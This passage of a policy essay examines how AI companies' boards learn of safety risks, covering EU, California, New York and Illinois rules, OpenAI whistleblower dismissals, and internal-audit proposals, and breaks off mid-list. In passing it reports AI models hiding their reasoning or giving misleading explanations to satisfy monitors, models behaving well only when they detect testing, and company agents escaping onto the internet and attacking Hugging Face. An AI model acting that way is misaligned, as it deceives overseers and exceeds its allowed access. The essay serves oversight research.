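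European lawyers call the people who supervise a company's executives its "management body in its supervisory function". At a Delaware company, this is roughly the board of directors when it oversees management. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that the code divides responsibility for risk among five levels, with the supervisory body at the top. A company can replace this body with "another independent body", such as a council, so its directors might not oversee safety.

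The code describes an arrangement that a company can adopt to show that it has divided these responsibilities properly:

| Task | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the supervisory body, or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
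| Giving assurance that the procedures are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar person, with outside help where appropriate |

This closely resembles the banking scheme that Schuett adapted for AI companies. Its most useful feature for directors is assurance, a checked opinion on whether the company's procedures for finding and reducing risk are good enough. The head of internal audit gives this opinion to the supervisory body, so the board has a source of information that executives do not control.

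However, assurance covers procedures rather than individual findings. An auditor could accurately tell the directors in March that the company tests its models properly, and the testers could find in April that a new model can design a pathogen. The code sets no deadline for telling the directors about that finding.

The regulator gets much more specific information. A company that follows the code sends a detailed report on each covered model to the AI Office, part of the Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market. It must update the report if new evidence seriously undermines its case for accepting the risks. Outside evaluators also test many of these models, and their findings go into the report. The company must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It could send all of this to the AI Office without sharing any of it with its directors.

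The code's whistleblowing terms, listed under healthy risk culture, include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. These terms cover more people than California's category of "covered employees", but they do not require the company to pass a worker's complaint on to the board. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also protected people who report violations of the AI Act. It normally requires a company to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months, but it does not require the company to tell its directors.

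The code is not legally binding, as the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the AI Act until official European standards are ready. A company that doesn't sign can show this in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

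A signatory that ignores the code's terms on board oversight gives up its easiest defense, but the Commission would still have to show that the company violated the AI Act itself before fining it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding information or ordering a company to recall a model. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

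### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The law gives directors no role in meeting either requirement.

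Legislators removed the whistleblower protections from the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The removal matters less because New York's general whistleblower law already protects workers, including those outside safety teams, who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to the public. But New York does not require anyone to pass such a warning on to the board.

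The revision also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer now faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state can enforce the act.

Illinois copied California's arrangement for directors almost word for word. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the whistleblower rules begin on January 1, 2027. From then on, a large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, with the same exception for the accused. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents much sooner, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred.

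Penalties in Illinois can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can seek them. Unlike California's penalties, they may apply to a failure to inform directors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* penalizes failing to "transmit a compliant document" that any part of the act requires, and the act also requires developers to share complaints with directors quarterly. A developer would argue that sharing a complaint with its own directors isn't transmitting a document, and no court has settled the question.

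Illinois differs from other states in requiring an annual independent audit, starting on January 1, 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, consider this a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry them out. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's fee to the result.

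Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. It does not have to give the report to its board. Directors can ask for the full version, but if they don't, they may see only what the company publishes on its website. The audit covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency. The channel for staff reports is in a different section, so the auditor does not have to check whether those reports reached the directors.

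### A federal bill and a White House accord

A bipartisan group of senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it remains a proposal. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI-related violations of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. They could report internally, to federal officials or to Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court for reinstatement and back pay. Employers could not use contracts to take away these rights.

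The bill would cover many people whom California's law leaves out, including contractors and employees outside the safety teams. But it would only protect people who choose to speak, and would not require an executive who received a warning to pass it to the board or the government.

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It has four layers: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the auditors, and to make sure the company fixes any problems.

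As written, this is better for directors than any of the state laws. The controls must monitor what models can do during training as well as after release, so the committee could learn of a worrying ability even if no employee complained and nothing went wrong. The reports would also come from the people who run the controls and the people who check them, rather than from a chief executive summarizing their work.

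But the accord creates no new legal requirement, as Mascellino noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It does not specify how often the committee must receive reports or which results they must include, and it has no penalties. A company could satisfy its wording with one reassuring presentation a year. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common auditor or testing method. The signatories agreed to meet to develop standards and acknowledged that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

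State law could give the accord a little force. California bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely announced that its committee was receiving these reports could therefore owe up to $1 million. It would be much harder to pursue a company that signed the accord and then said nothing more about it.

### A breakthrough nobody complains about

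Suppose testers find in February that an unreleased model can do most of the company's research with little supervision. The research team is delighted, nobody thinks the company has broken a rule, and the model has caused no harm. The table shows who would have to hear about this result, or about safety more generally.

| Text | Status | What must reach directors | What must reach the government |
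|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff reports, every quarter | Incidents within 15 days, and summaries of internal risk assessments about every three months |
| EU code | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable | Assurance about procedures, which may go to another independent body | Model reports and serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Effective January 1, 2027 | Nothing | Incidents within 72 hours, and similar summaries |
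| Illinois's SB 315 | Begins January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | Staff reports, every quarter | Incidents within 72 hours, similar summaries and redacted audits |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Proposed | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Reports from control teams and auditors | Nothing |

None of the binding laws requires an executive to tell the board about the February result. Delaware's duties might require it, but a stockholder would usually have to prove bad faith. In California, the testers' finding could reach the Office of Emergency Services within about three months if the company assesses whether using the model in-house creates a catastrophic risk. The directors might never see the summary, although they can dismiss the chief executive or cancel the model and the office cannot.

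The best argument for closing this gap is that it would take very little work. A large developer already prepares the summaries for the state, and could send them to its directors the same day in one email. Directors would also no longer have to depend on a brave employee to inform them. Staff are most likely to complain about a danger that alarms them, and they may not be alarmed by a breakthrough that makes their shares more valuable.

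New York already has a similar rule for financial companies. Its Department of Financial Services requires the security chiefs of many banks and insurers to report in writing to the board, or an equivalent body, at least once a year, and to report material problems promptly to the board or senior officers. The same department will house the office that administers the RAISE Act. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that this office can write rules. It might adopt a similar reporting rule for AI developers, though a developer could argue that the legislature never authorized it to regulate reporting to boards.

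The strongest objection is that "capability advance" is very hard to define in a statute. Anthropic and outside experts have disagreed about whether its models crossed a threshold that the company wrote itself, and legislators would probably write a less workable one. If a vague definition carried penalties, cautious lawyers would send the board everything, and the February result would be hundreds of pages into the board's papers. A precise definition would soon be out of date. Executives might also run fewer tests if each result could create a legal duty to report it.

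Other states may also lack the authority, since Delaware law normally governs officers' duties to the board at most of these companies. California avoided some of that difficulty by attaching its requirement to a law on employee complaints. A general duty for officers to brief directors would be easier to challenge. Opponents can also argue that a board that wants this information can already demand it, and that a law can't make an uninterested director read it.

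That last point is true, but it doesn't help a director who doesn't know there is anything to ask for. The objections about definitions apply mainly to a rule that requires a report whenever a model makes an important advance. They are much weaker against a rule that requires the company to give directors whatever it sends the state, along with the full assessment behind it, because the law already defines what the state gets. Executives could still avoid the duty by never assessing the model, so the rule would also have to require assessments on a fixed schedule. If California added this rule to the transparency rules instead of the Labor Code, a company that didn't give its directors this material could face the $1 million penalty.

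## Staff who go past executives, and what happened to them

In 2022 an OpenAI employee stopped a director in a hallway and mentioned a model test that the chief executive had not disclosed. Staff can also reach directors by sending a memo, using an anonymous channel or answering a director's questions. Going directly to directors usually adds little, because an executive who takes a finding seriously will report it with more context than a tester could. It matters when the executive keeps information from the board, perhaps because he doubts the finding, wants the launch to go ahead or is the subject of the complaint.

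Staff who go past an executive to warn the board take a large risk, because the executive controls their jobs and directors may find it hard to act on a warning without revealing who sent it.

### The Q* letter

According to Postimees' *Teadlased*, an Estonian account of a Reuters report, several OpenAI researchers wrote to the board before Altman's removal to warn of a powerful discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Reuters reported this in November 2023, as Altman was returning to the company. Two unnamed sources called the letter and the algorithm key developments before his removal. The project was called Q*, and its model could reportedly solve some math problems at the level of grade-school students.

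Reuters had not seen the letter. One of its sources said Murati had told staff about it, but OpenAI said she had only told them what journalists were about to report. The Verge then cited an unnamed person who said that the board never received a letter about such a breakthrough and that research progress played no part in the dismissal.

Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had already told staff in a memo that the directors had not acted over safety or security practices. He blamed "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board", according to Techyes' *OpenAI’s COO told employees* (2023). The memo and Toner's later denial are good evidence about why the directors acted, but they don't establish whether a letter arrived, because directors can receive a warning, think it exaggerated and dismiss the chief executive for something else. Both press accounts could be true if the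 researchers wrote only to Sutskever, who was a director as well as their chief scientist, though that is a guess.

Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry, which journalists also gave as the code name of the company's first reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and other developers soon built their own. If the researchers did write to the board, they recognized an important method while it was still solving grade-school math and its test scores were far below any plausible capability threshold, so a duty to report that began at a fixed score would not have covered Q*.

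None of these accounts describes a director asking to see Q* or seeking a second opinion on it. This could be because no letter came, or because it came while four of the six directors were busy removing Altman.

### Security warnings and the Aschenbrenner memo

There is better evidence that staff warned OpenAI's directors about security. In a November 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, five people said employees raised concerns even before ChatGPT launched and took them to top executives and the board. Anyone with access to the company's code could read technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI also did not regularly check the security of internal tools such as its testing sandboxes. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps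 much of its most sensitive work in restricted repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Sutskever and Leike's safety team, wrote a memo about his concerns in 2023. He titled it "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" because he feared China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He sent it to some directors after an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal discussions and took details about GPT-4.

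Executives had told staff and the board about that break-in, but not the public or the FBI, according to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, a Swedish account of a *New York Times* report. Aschenbrenner added his judgment, which the executives did not share, that the company's defenses were too weak to keep out a foreign government. A duty to report incidents would not have made executives tell the directors about that disagreement.

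The memo apparently had some effect. Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024 that directors had hassled the executives about security, and that the executives were unhappy with him for sharing the memo. By his account, which Mowshowitz quoted in *OpenAI #8*, human resources then gave him an official warning for sending it to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

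OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that both dismissals followed an internal investigation into leaks. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He said the confidential part was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. According to Mowshowitz, he also claimed that OpenAI told him this was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. Before his dismissal, investigators had asked about his team's loyalty to the company and his activity during Altman's removal.

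OpenAI denied that Aschenbrenner's criticism of its security had led to his dismissal. Izmailov's case gives that denial some support, because he also lost his job over alleged leaks and is not known to have written to the directors. But OpenAI may have had both reasons for dismissing Aschenbrenner. If someone at the company did make the remark about the memo, he was dismissed rather than warned because he went to the board. He also had few directors left to appeal to, since Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their seats and Altman had rejoined the board in March.

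Apart from the questions Aschenbrenner described, the public accounts don't show what the directors did about security. OpenAI hired its current security chief in October 2024. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and nearly four years after the first warnings, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

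In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Anyone who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had recently quit, said he gave up equity so he could criticize OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

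Altman apologized and wrote of the threat to equity, "I did not know this was happening and I should have," as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. Piper then reported that in 2023 he had signed company documents that gave the company power to take back equity. People sign long documents without reading them, so his signature does not prove that he knew. In the same month as his apology, OpenAI released current and former staff from their promises not to criticize it.

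If Altman really didn't know, he could not have told the directors. Former employees could have, but the agreements gave them a financial reason to keep quiet. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* reported that current OpenAI staff had no way to give information confidentially to the WilmerHale investigators reviewing Altman's removal.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome companies' financial reasons to avoid oversight, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* noted. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

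1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by withholding earned pay or equity.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to bring concerns about risk to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise these concerns with the same bodies or the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
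4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Their second request would have let Aschenbrenner send his memo to the directors anonymously. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee who is certain of a danger may decide too quickly that the other channels have failed.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had filed a complaint with the SEC, alleging that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman to show what had changed, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). A spokesperson answered that OpenAI's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. The spokesperson gave no similar assurance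 to employees who wanted to write to a board director.

That October, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use non-disparagement terms to discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. Both companies thus moved toward meeting the first request. California's SB 53 made part of the second request law in 2026 by requiring an anonymous reporting channel.

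### The dismissals of October 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team called several employees into meetings and asked three of them, the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

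Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack on Hugging Face. He had argued inside OpenAI that METR was not getting enough access. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. By August he and others had written a proposal, and he said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Wang had signed a call by staff at several companies to slow AI development, and the three credit her with coining the term "pacing" for this.

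On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began to look for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face logs. Some of the researchers had set the messaging app Signal to delete their chats with him. Greenblatt denied leaking anything confidential to The Information, and all three researchers denied ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with outsiders.

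On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that Balesni had worked "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", had kept his managers informed and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. If so, at least one executive knew he was dealing with the board.

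They also mentioned rumors inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo". They wrote that nobody had raised it with them, so they had had no chance to respond to what they believed was a mistaken assumption. They did not explain what the memo was. OpenAI would have had a serious complaint if the rumor was that someone had passed a confidential board paper to outsiders. But if the rumor was that someone had sent the directors a safety warning, punishing the researchers for it would repeat what Aschenbrenner says happened to him.

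OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They also wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

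Wang's case is the most puzzling. She said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she said the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, so the only remaining accusation is a general one about sensitive information.

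The three had written to directors, but research leaders replied publicly, and their reply did not mention any inquiry by the safety committee. These accounts also don't cover what the board member did with Balesni's proposal in August. OpenAI did say it agreed that companies needed a joint commitment to keep models' reasoning readable.

The researchers had also urged OpenAI to let outside safety experts work inside the company, as Altman had promised. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally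 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to more employees, but someone who wants to report an executive quietly could not safely start with Apollo.

### Retaliation or discipline

An employee can raise a valid alarm and also break a rule that deserves dismissal. Whether the researchers were right about AI risk therefore reveals little about why they lost their jobs. Other evidence would reveal more:

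| Evidence | Favors discipline | Favors retaliation | Publicly known about the 2026 dismissals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Clear and in force beforehand | Invented or reinterpreted afterwards | OpenAI calls it clear; the researchers say policies for the METR inquiry were still developing |
| Similar cases | Others who did the same lost their jobs | Only critics did | OpenAI questioned other staff, with no outcome reported |
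| The stated reason | Specific, written and consistent | Vague or changing | The three say they got nothing specific in writing |
| The decision-makers | Had no stake in the criticism | Were the people criticized | Unclear |
| The information | Secret and harmful to release | Harmless or already cleared | Disputed |

The best evidence would probably be how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same thing. Suppose it found that six had used disappearing messages with outside researchers. If it dismissed only the three who had criticized the company, that would be strong evidence of retaliation. OpenAI's account would be much more credible if it dismissed all six, including some who had never complained.

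The timing is weaker evidence, because the dismissals came soon after both the researchers' most visible safety work and a leak that OpenAI would have investigated no matter who was involved. The disappearing messages are also inconclusive. They may have hidden a leak, though Korbak called the setting a basic security practice across Silicon Valley, and no one can now read the messages to check.

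OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish its evidence, since doing so might expose the secrets it says it was protecting and harm three people's careers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, acknowledged this but thought OpenAI's record justified skepticism. He suggested that an early test of its good faith would be whether it set clear rules for working with outside safety groups.

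OpenAI could also give the evidence to its safety committee without publishing it. The committee's members could read the investigation file, interview the three and find out what happened to everyone else under suspicion. If they then said publicly that the grounds were sound, outsiders would still have to trust them, but that would be better than having to trust the executives who made the decision.

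Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. They do so even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, because staff can be afraid to speak up whether or not the dismissals were justified. Korbak said former colleagues were telling him that they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders.

### What confidentiality can justify

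AI companies have good reasons to worry about spies. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Openness inside a company makes theft easier, as Aschenbrenner had complained, so a safety researcher may want tighter secrecy than the executives do.

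Secrecy can serve safety in other ways. After the story about Astra appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried about starting a race to build models that people cannot monitor. The three dismissed researchers agreed that the leak had damaged their own effort to prevent such a race. Anthropic offers METR's staff "employee-like access" but tells its employees not to share model architectures with them.

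These are strong arguments for limiting what staff tell outsiders, but much weaker ones for limiting what they tell directors, who owe the company confidentiality. A memo that lists a company's security holes still should not go to a director's personal inbox, and a director with a stake in a competitor may need to stay out of some discussions. Directors also need to hear from the executive before acting, because a worried employee may be wrong or know only part of the story. OpenAI's directors learned this from Sutskever's memo, which relied heavily on secondhand accounts. So a company can reasonably control how staff send safety information to the board, but it has little excuse for punishing them for sending it.

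Staff who don't trust the route to the board may go to the press instead. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

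The sources were anonymous, and people who talk to a reporter may be more alarmed than their colleagues. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to strengthen security.

These accounts do not show whether any of the employees had first gone to a director. If none had, an outside director at Anthropic could have learned of their fears from the news on the same day the company's new shareholders did.

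## Proposals for reporting lines that executives do not control

The employees who warned OpenAI's directors did so on their own initiative and at some risk to their jobs. Governance researchers want to make such reporting part of someone's job. Their proposals, most of which come from banking, would give directors several sources of information about the same danger, so that no single executive decides what the board hears.

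### One test result, three lines

The three lines of defense model divides work on risk among three groups of staff. The first line builds the product and manages its risks. The second line consists of risk specialists who help and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

Schuett, who adapted the model to AI companies, dated it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and found it became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organization followed it.

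Suppose a developer tests whether an unreleased model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The test has 50 laboratory problems, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model solves 25. The model solves 19 and refuses to answer 14.

The head of research, in the first line, tells the board that the model scored 19 and is below the threshold, which is true.

The risk staff, who form the second line, notice the model's refusals. A thief who copied the model could remove the training that makes it refuse, so the staff repeat the test on a version without that training. That version solves 29, and the chief risk officer tells the board's risk committee that a stolen copy would be over the threshold.

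The auditors review the company's last five tests instead of testing the model again, and find that the research team chose which version to use each time. In three of the five, the team used the version that refuses and never told the board. The head of audit tells the directors that they can't rely on those three results.

The directors would probably have approved the release if they had seen only the first report. The second report covers this model, and the third covers possible problems with older models that may already be on sale.

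Directors can question technical evidence even if, as a common objection holds, they can't judge it. A director who knows no biology can't tell whether 19 or 29 is the better measure of danger, but can see that two reports disagree and ask why. A committee with one technically trained member, such as OpenAI's, can also press for a proper answer.

More reports can make things worse, though. Auditors use the term "assurance fatigue" for what happens when a board receives too many uncoordinated checks. The usual remedy is to coordinate the checks, which saves time. But if the risk officer and the auditors settled their differences before the meeting, the directors would get a single report and miss the disagreement.

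Critics of the model also worry that each of the three groups will leave the hard work to the other two. Schuett took seriously both this concern and the complaint that second-line staff are often too close to the people who bring in revenue and lack the skill to challenge them. In 2022 he found no public evidence that any big technology company or AI lab had adopted the full model. The White House accord of 2026 promises something similar to the model.

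### A chief risk officer who can reach the board

The chief risk officer is the most senior executive in the second line. Schuett recommended that this officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, so that the chief executive can't keep a finding from the committee.

Letting a safety officer report directly to the board won't help much if the chief executive can fire the officer for doing so. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, therefore wants a bank's board or its risk committee to approve the appointment and dismissal of the chief risk officer. An AI developer could adopt the same rule for its safety officer by adding a sentence to the charter of its own board's risk committee.

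Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest thing at a leading developer to a reporting line that executives do not control. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found it unclear whether the officer makes decisions or checks them. The difference matters because the officer approves releases together with the chief executive. If the officer approves a model in May and discovers in June that its safeguards don't work, the officer would have to admit a mistake when telling the directors.

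Anthropic could take the officer out of the approval process, which would make the reports to directors more independent. But the officer would also lose the power to refuse a release, and warning a committee that might not meet until next month is a poor substitute. A large enough company could have one person approve releases and another report to the directors.

### The case for internal audit

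Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a board gets a fuller picture from two separate reports, one from the chief risk officer on how large a risk is and one from the head of audit on how far to trust the chief risk officer.

Schuett gave several reasons to distrust a developer's own tests. The company may never have tested for a particular ability, or a laboratory test may not predict what the model does in the real world. The people who build a model often test it too, and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Some future models might behave well only because they have detected that they are being tested. An auditor could ask how the company chose its tests and sit in on the meetings where staff interpret the results.

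Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety policy in substance, especially where an honest assessment would force it to pause. The final memo will show that the company completed every required step, but an auditor who interviews the people who wrote it may learn that nobody considered any other conclusion.

Schuett's third argument is that whistleblowers could take their concerns to auditors. He imagined an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and whose research lead threatens to fire anyone who says so. The engineer could go to the auditors because they don't work for the research lead. Auditors might also have helped Leopold Aschenbrenner, who sent OpenAI's directors a memo about security. They could have tested his claims and reported the results as their own, so that he didn't have to send a memo executives could punish him for.

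He wrote that it was difficult to tell what difference, if any, an audit unit would have made during OpenAI's crisis in 2023. An audit unit might at least have established whether the Deployment Safety Board had approved one GPT-4 enhancement or three, since that required only checking the records.

Audit slows people down, its value depends on who does it, and senior managers can capture it. A head of audit who hopes to become finance chief won't want to embarrass the chief executive, so the directors would have to control that person's pay and career themselves.

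The evidence that internal audit reduces risk is thin. One of the studies Schuett cited surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This is encouraging, but the study was small, measured only perceptions, and included no companies building models that might deceive their testers.

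### Who audits what, and how often

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out the practical choices. Their paper was partly a guide to carrying out the EU code of practice. They separated three subjects for an audit:

| Subject | A question an auditor might ask | Cost | How quickly the answer goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
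| The model | Do the tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do? | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Does anyone respond when the monitoring raises an alarm? | Medium | More slowly |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Low | Slowest |

Gomez and colleagues warned against buying only the cheapest audit. Their example was Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. An audit of governance alone could have given Equifax a good report, because the company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents. But it hadn't fixed a known flaw in its software, and attackers used it.

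Skeptics say that auditors lack the expertise to examine AI. This is a strong objection to audits of the model, which need scarce specialists, but it applies less to the other two kinds. Ordinary security auditors know how to check access rights and alarm logs. In the virus example, the auditors didn't need to understand virology to find out who had chosen the version for each test.

A company can hire the experts it lacks from outside. Gomez and colleagues preferred a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in specialists for particular jobs. Outsourcing everything looks more independent, but it shares more secrets with outsiders, and the outside firm may also want to sell the company consulting. Secrets are better protected when all the auditors are employees, but an engineer who moves into audit may end up checking a safeguard they designed, so they would need a waiting period before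 auditing their old team.

The choice doesn't have to be permanent. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its whole audit function in 2018, then used a mix of outside staff and its own, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

Wider access also raises the risk of leaks. The most sensitive material is technical, such as the model itself and detailed test logs. Auditors need it to say much about what a model can do. They also need interviews and incident records to judge whether a safeguard works in practice, since documents can show only how it is designed. Gomez and colleagues suggested letting auditors examine sensitive files on isolated computers, for a limited time and under monitoring. If a company still refuses access, the auditor should tell the board that its conclusion is weaker as a result.

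Two developers have shown that limited access is possible. OpenAI let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited period. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, it relied on interviews, written answers and a checklist. METR's method exposed less confidential information but depended more on Anthropic's honesty. An internal audit unit working for the directors could use both methods, though neither review was such an audit. The directors usually need only the auditor's conclusions, which are much less useful to a thief than the model.

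The objection that auditors arrive too late is harder to answer. Auditors in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days, so about three releases would fall between annual audits. They proposed annual audits for governance, more frequent audits of the riskiest areas after an incident, and continuous automated checks. But frequent audits take safety staff away from their work, and someone has to verify that the automated checks work properly.

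For emergencies, they suggested a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started one on May 26, 2026, when its staff first noticed agents getting onto the internet, it would have finished between July 7 and July 21. The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11. Auditors can find out why a warning was not acted on, but someone else has to pass on new warnings the day they are raised.

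### Models used only inside the company

Outside evaluators concentrate on models that a company is about to release. Gomez and colleagues found that these evaluations largely did not cover the risks of using a model inside the company before release. They also doubted that anyone could fully audit a model that its developers change every few days.

The systems around an unreleased model change more slowly than the model itself, so auditors can check them. They can ask who has access to the model, whether the logs record what it does, and whether staff can shut it down. An auditor who compared a list of tests with a list of monitors could have discovered that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

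A reporting duty could use the same kind of list. The head of internal audit might send the board's safety committee a monthly page with five entries for each model in use inside the company:

- the number of people and automated agents using it
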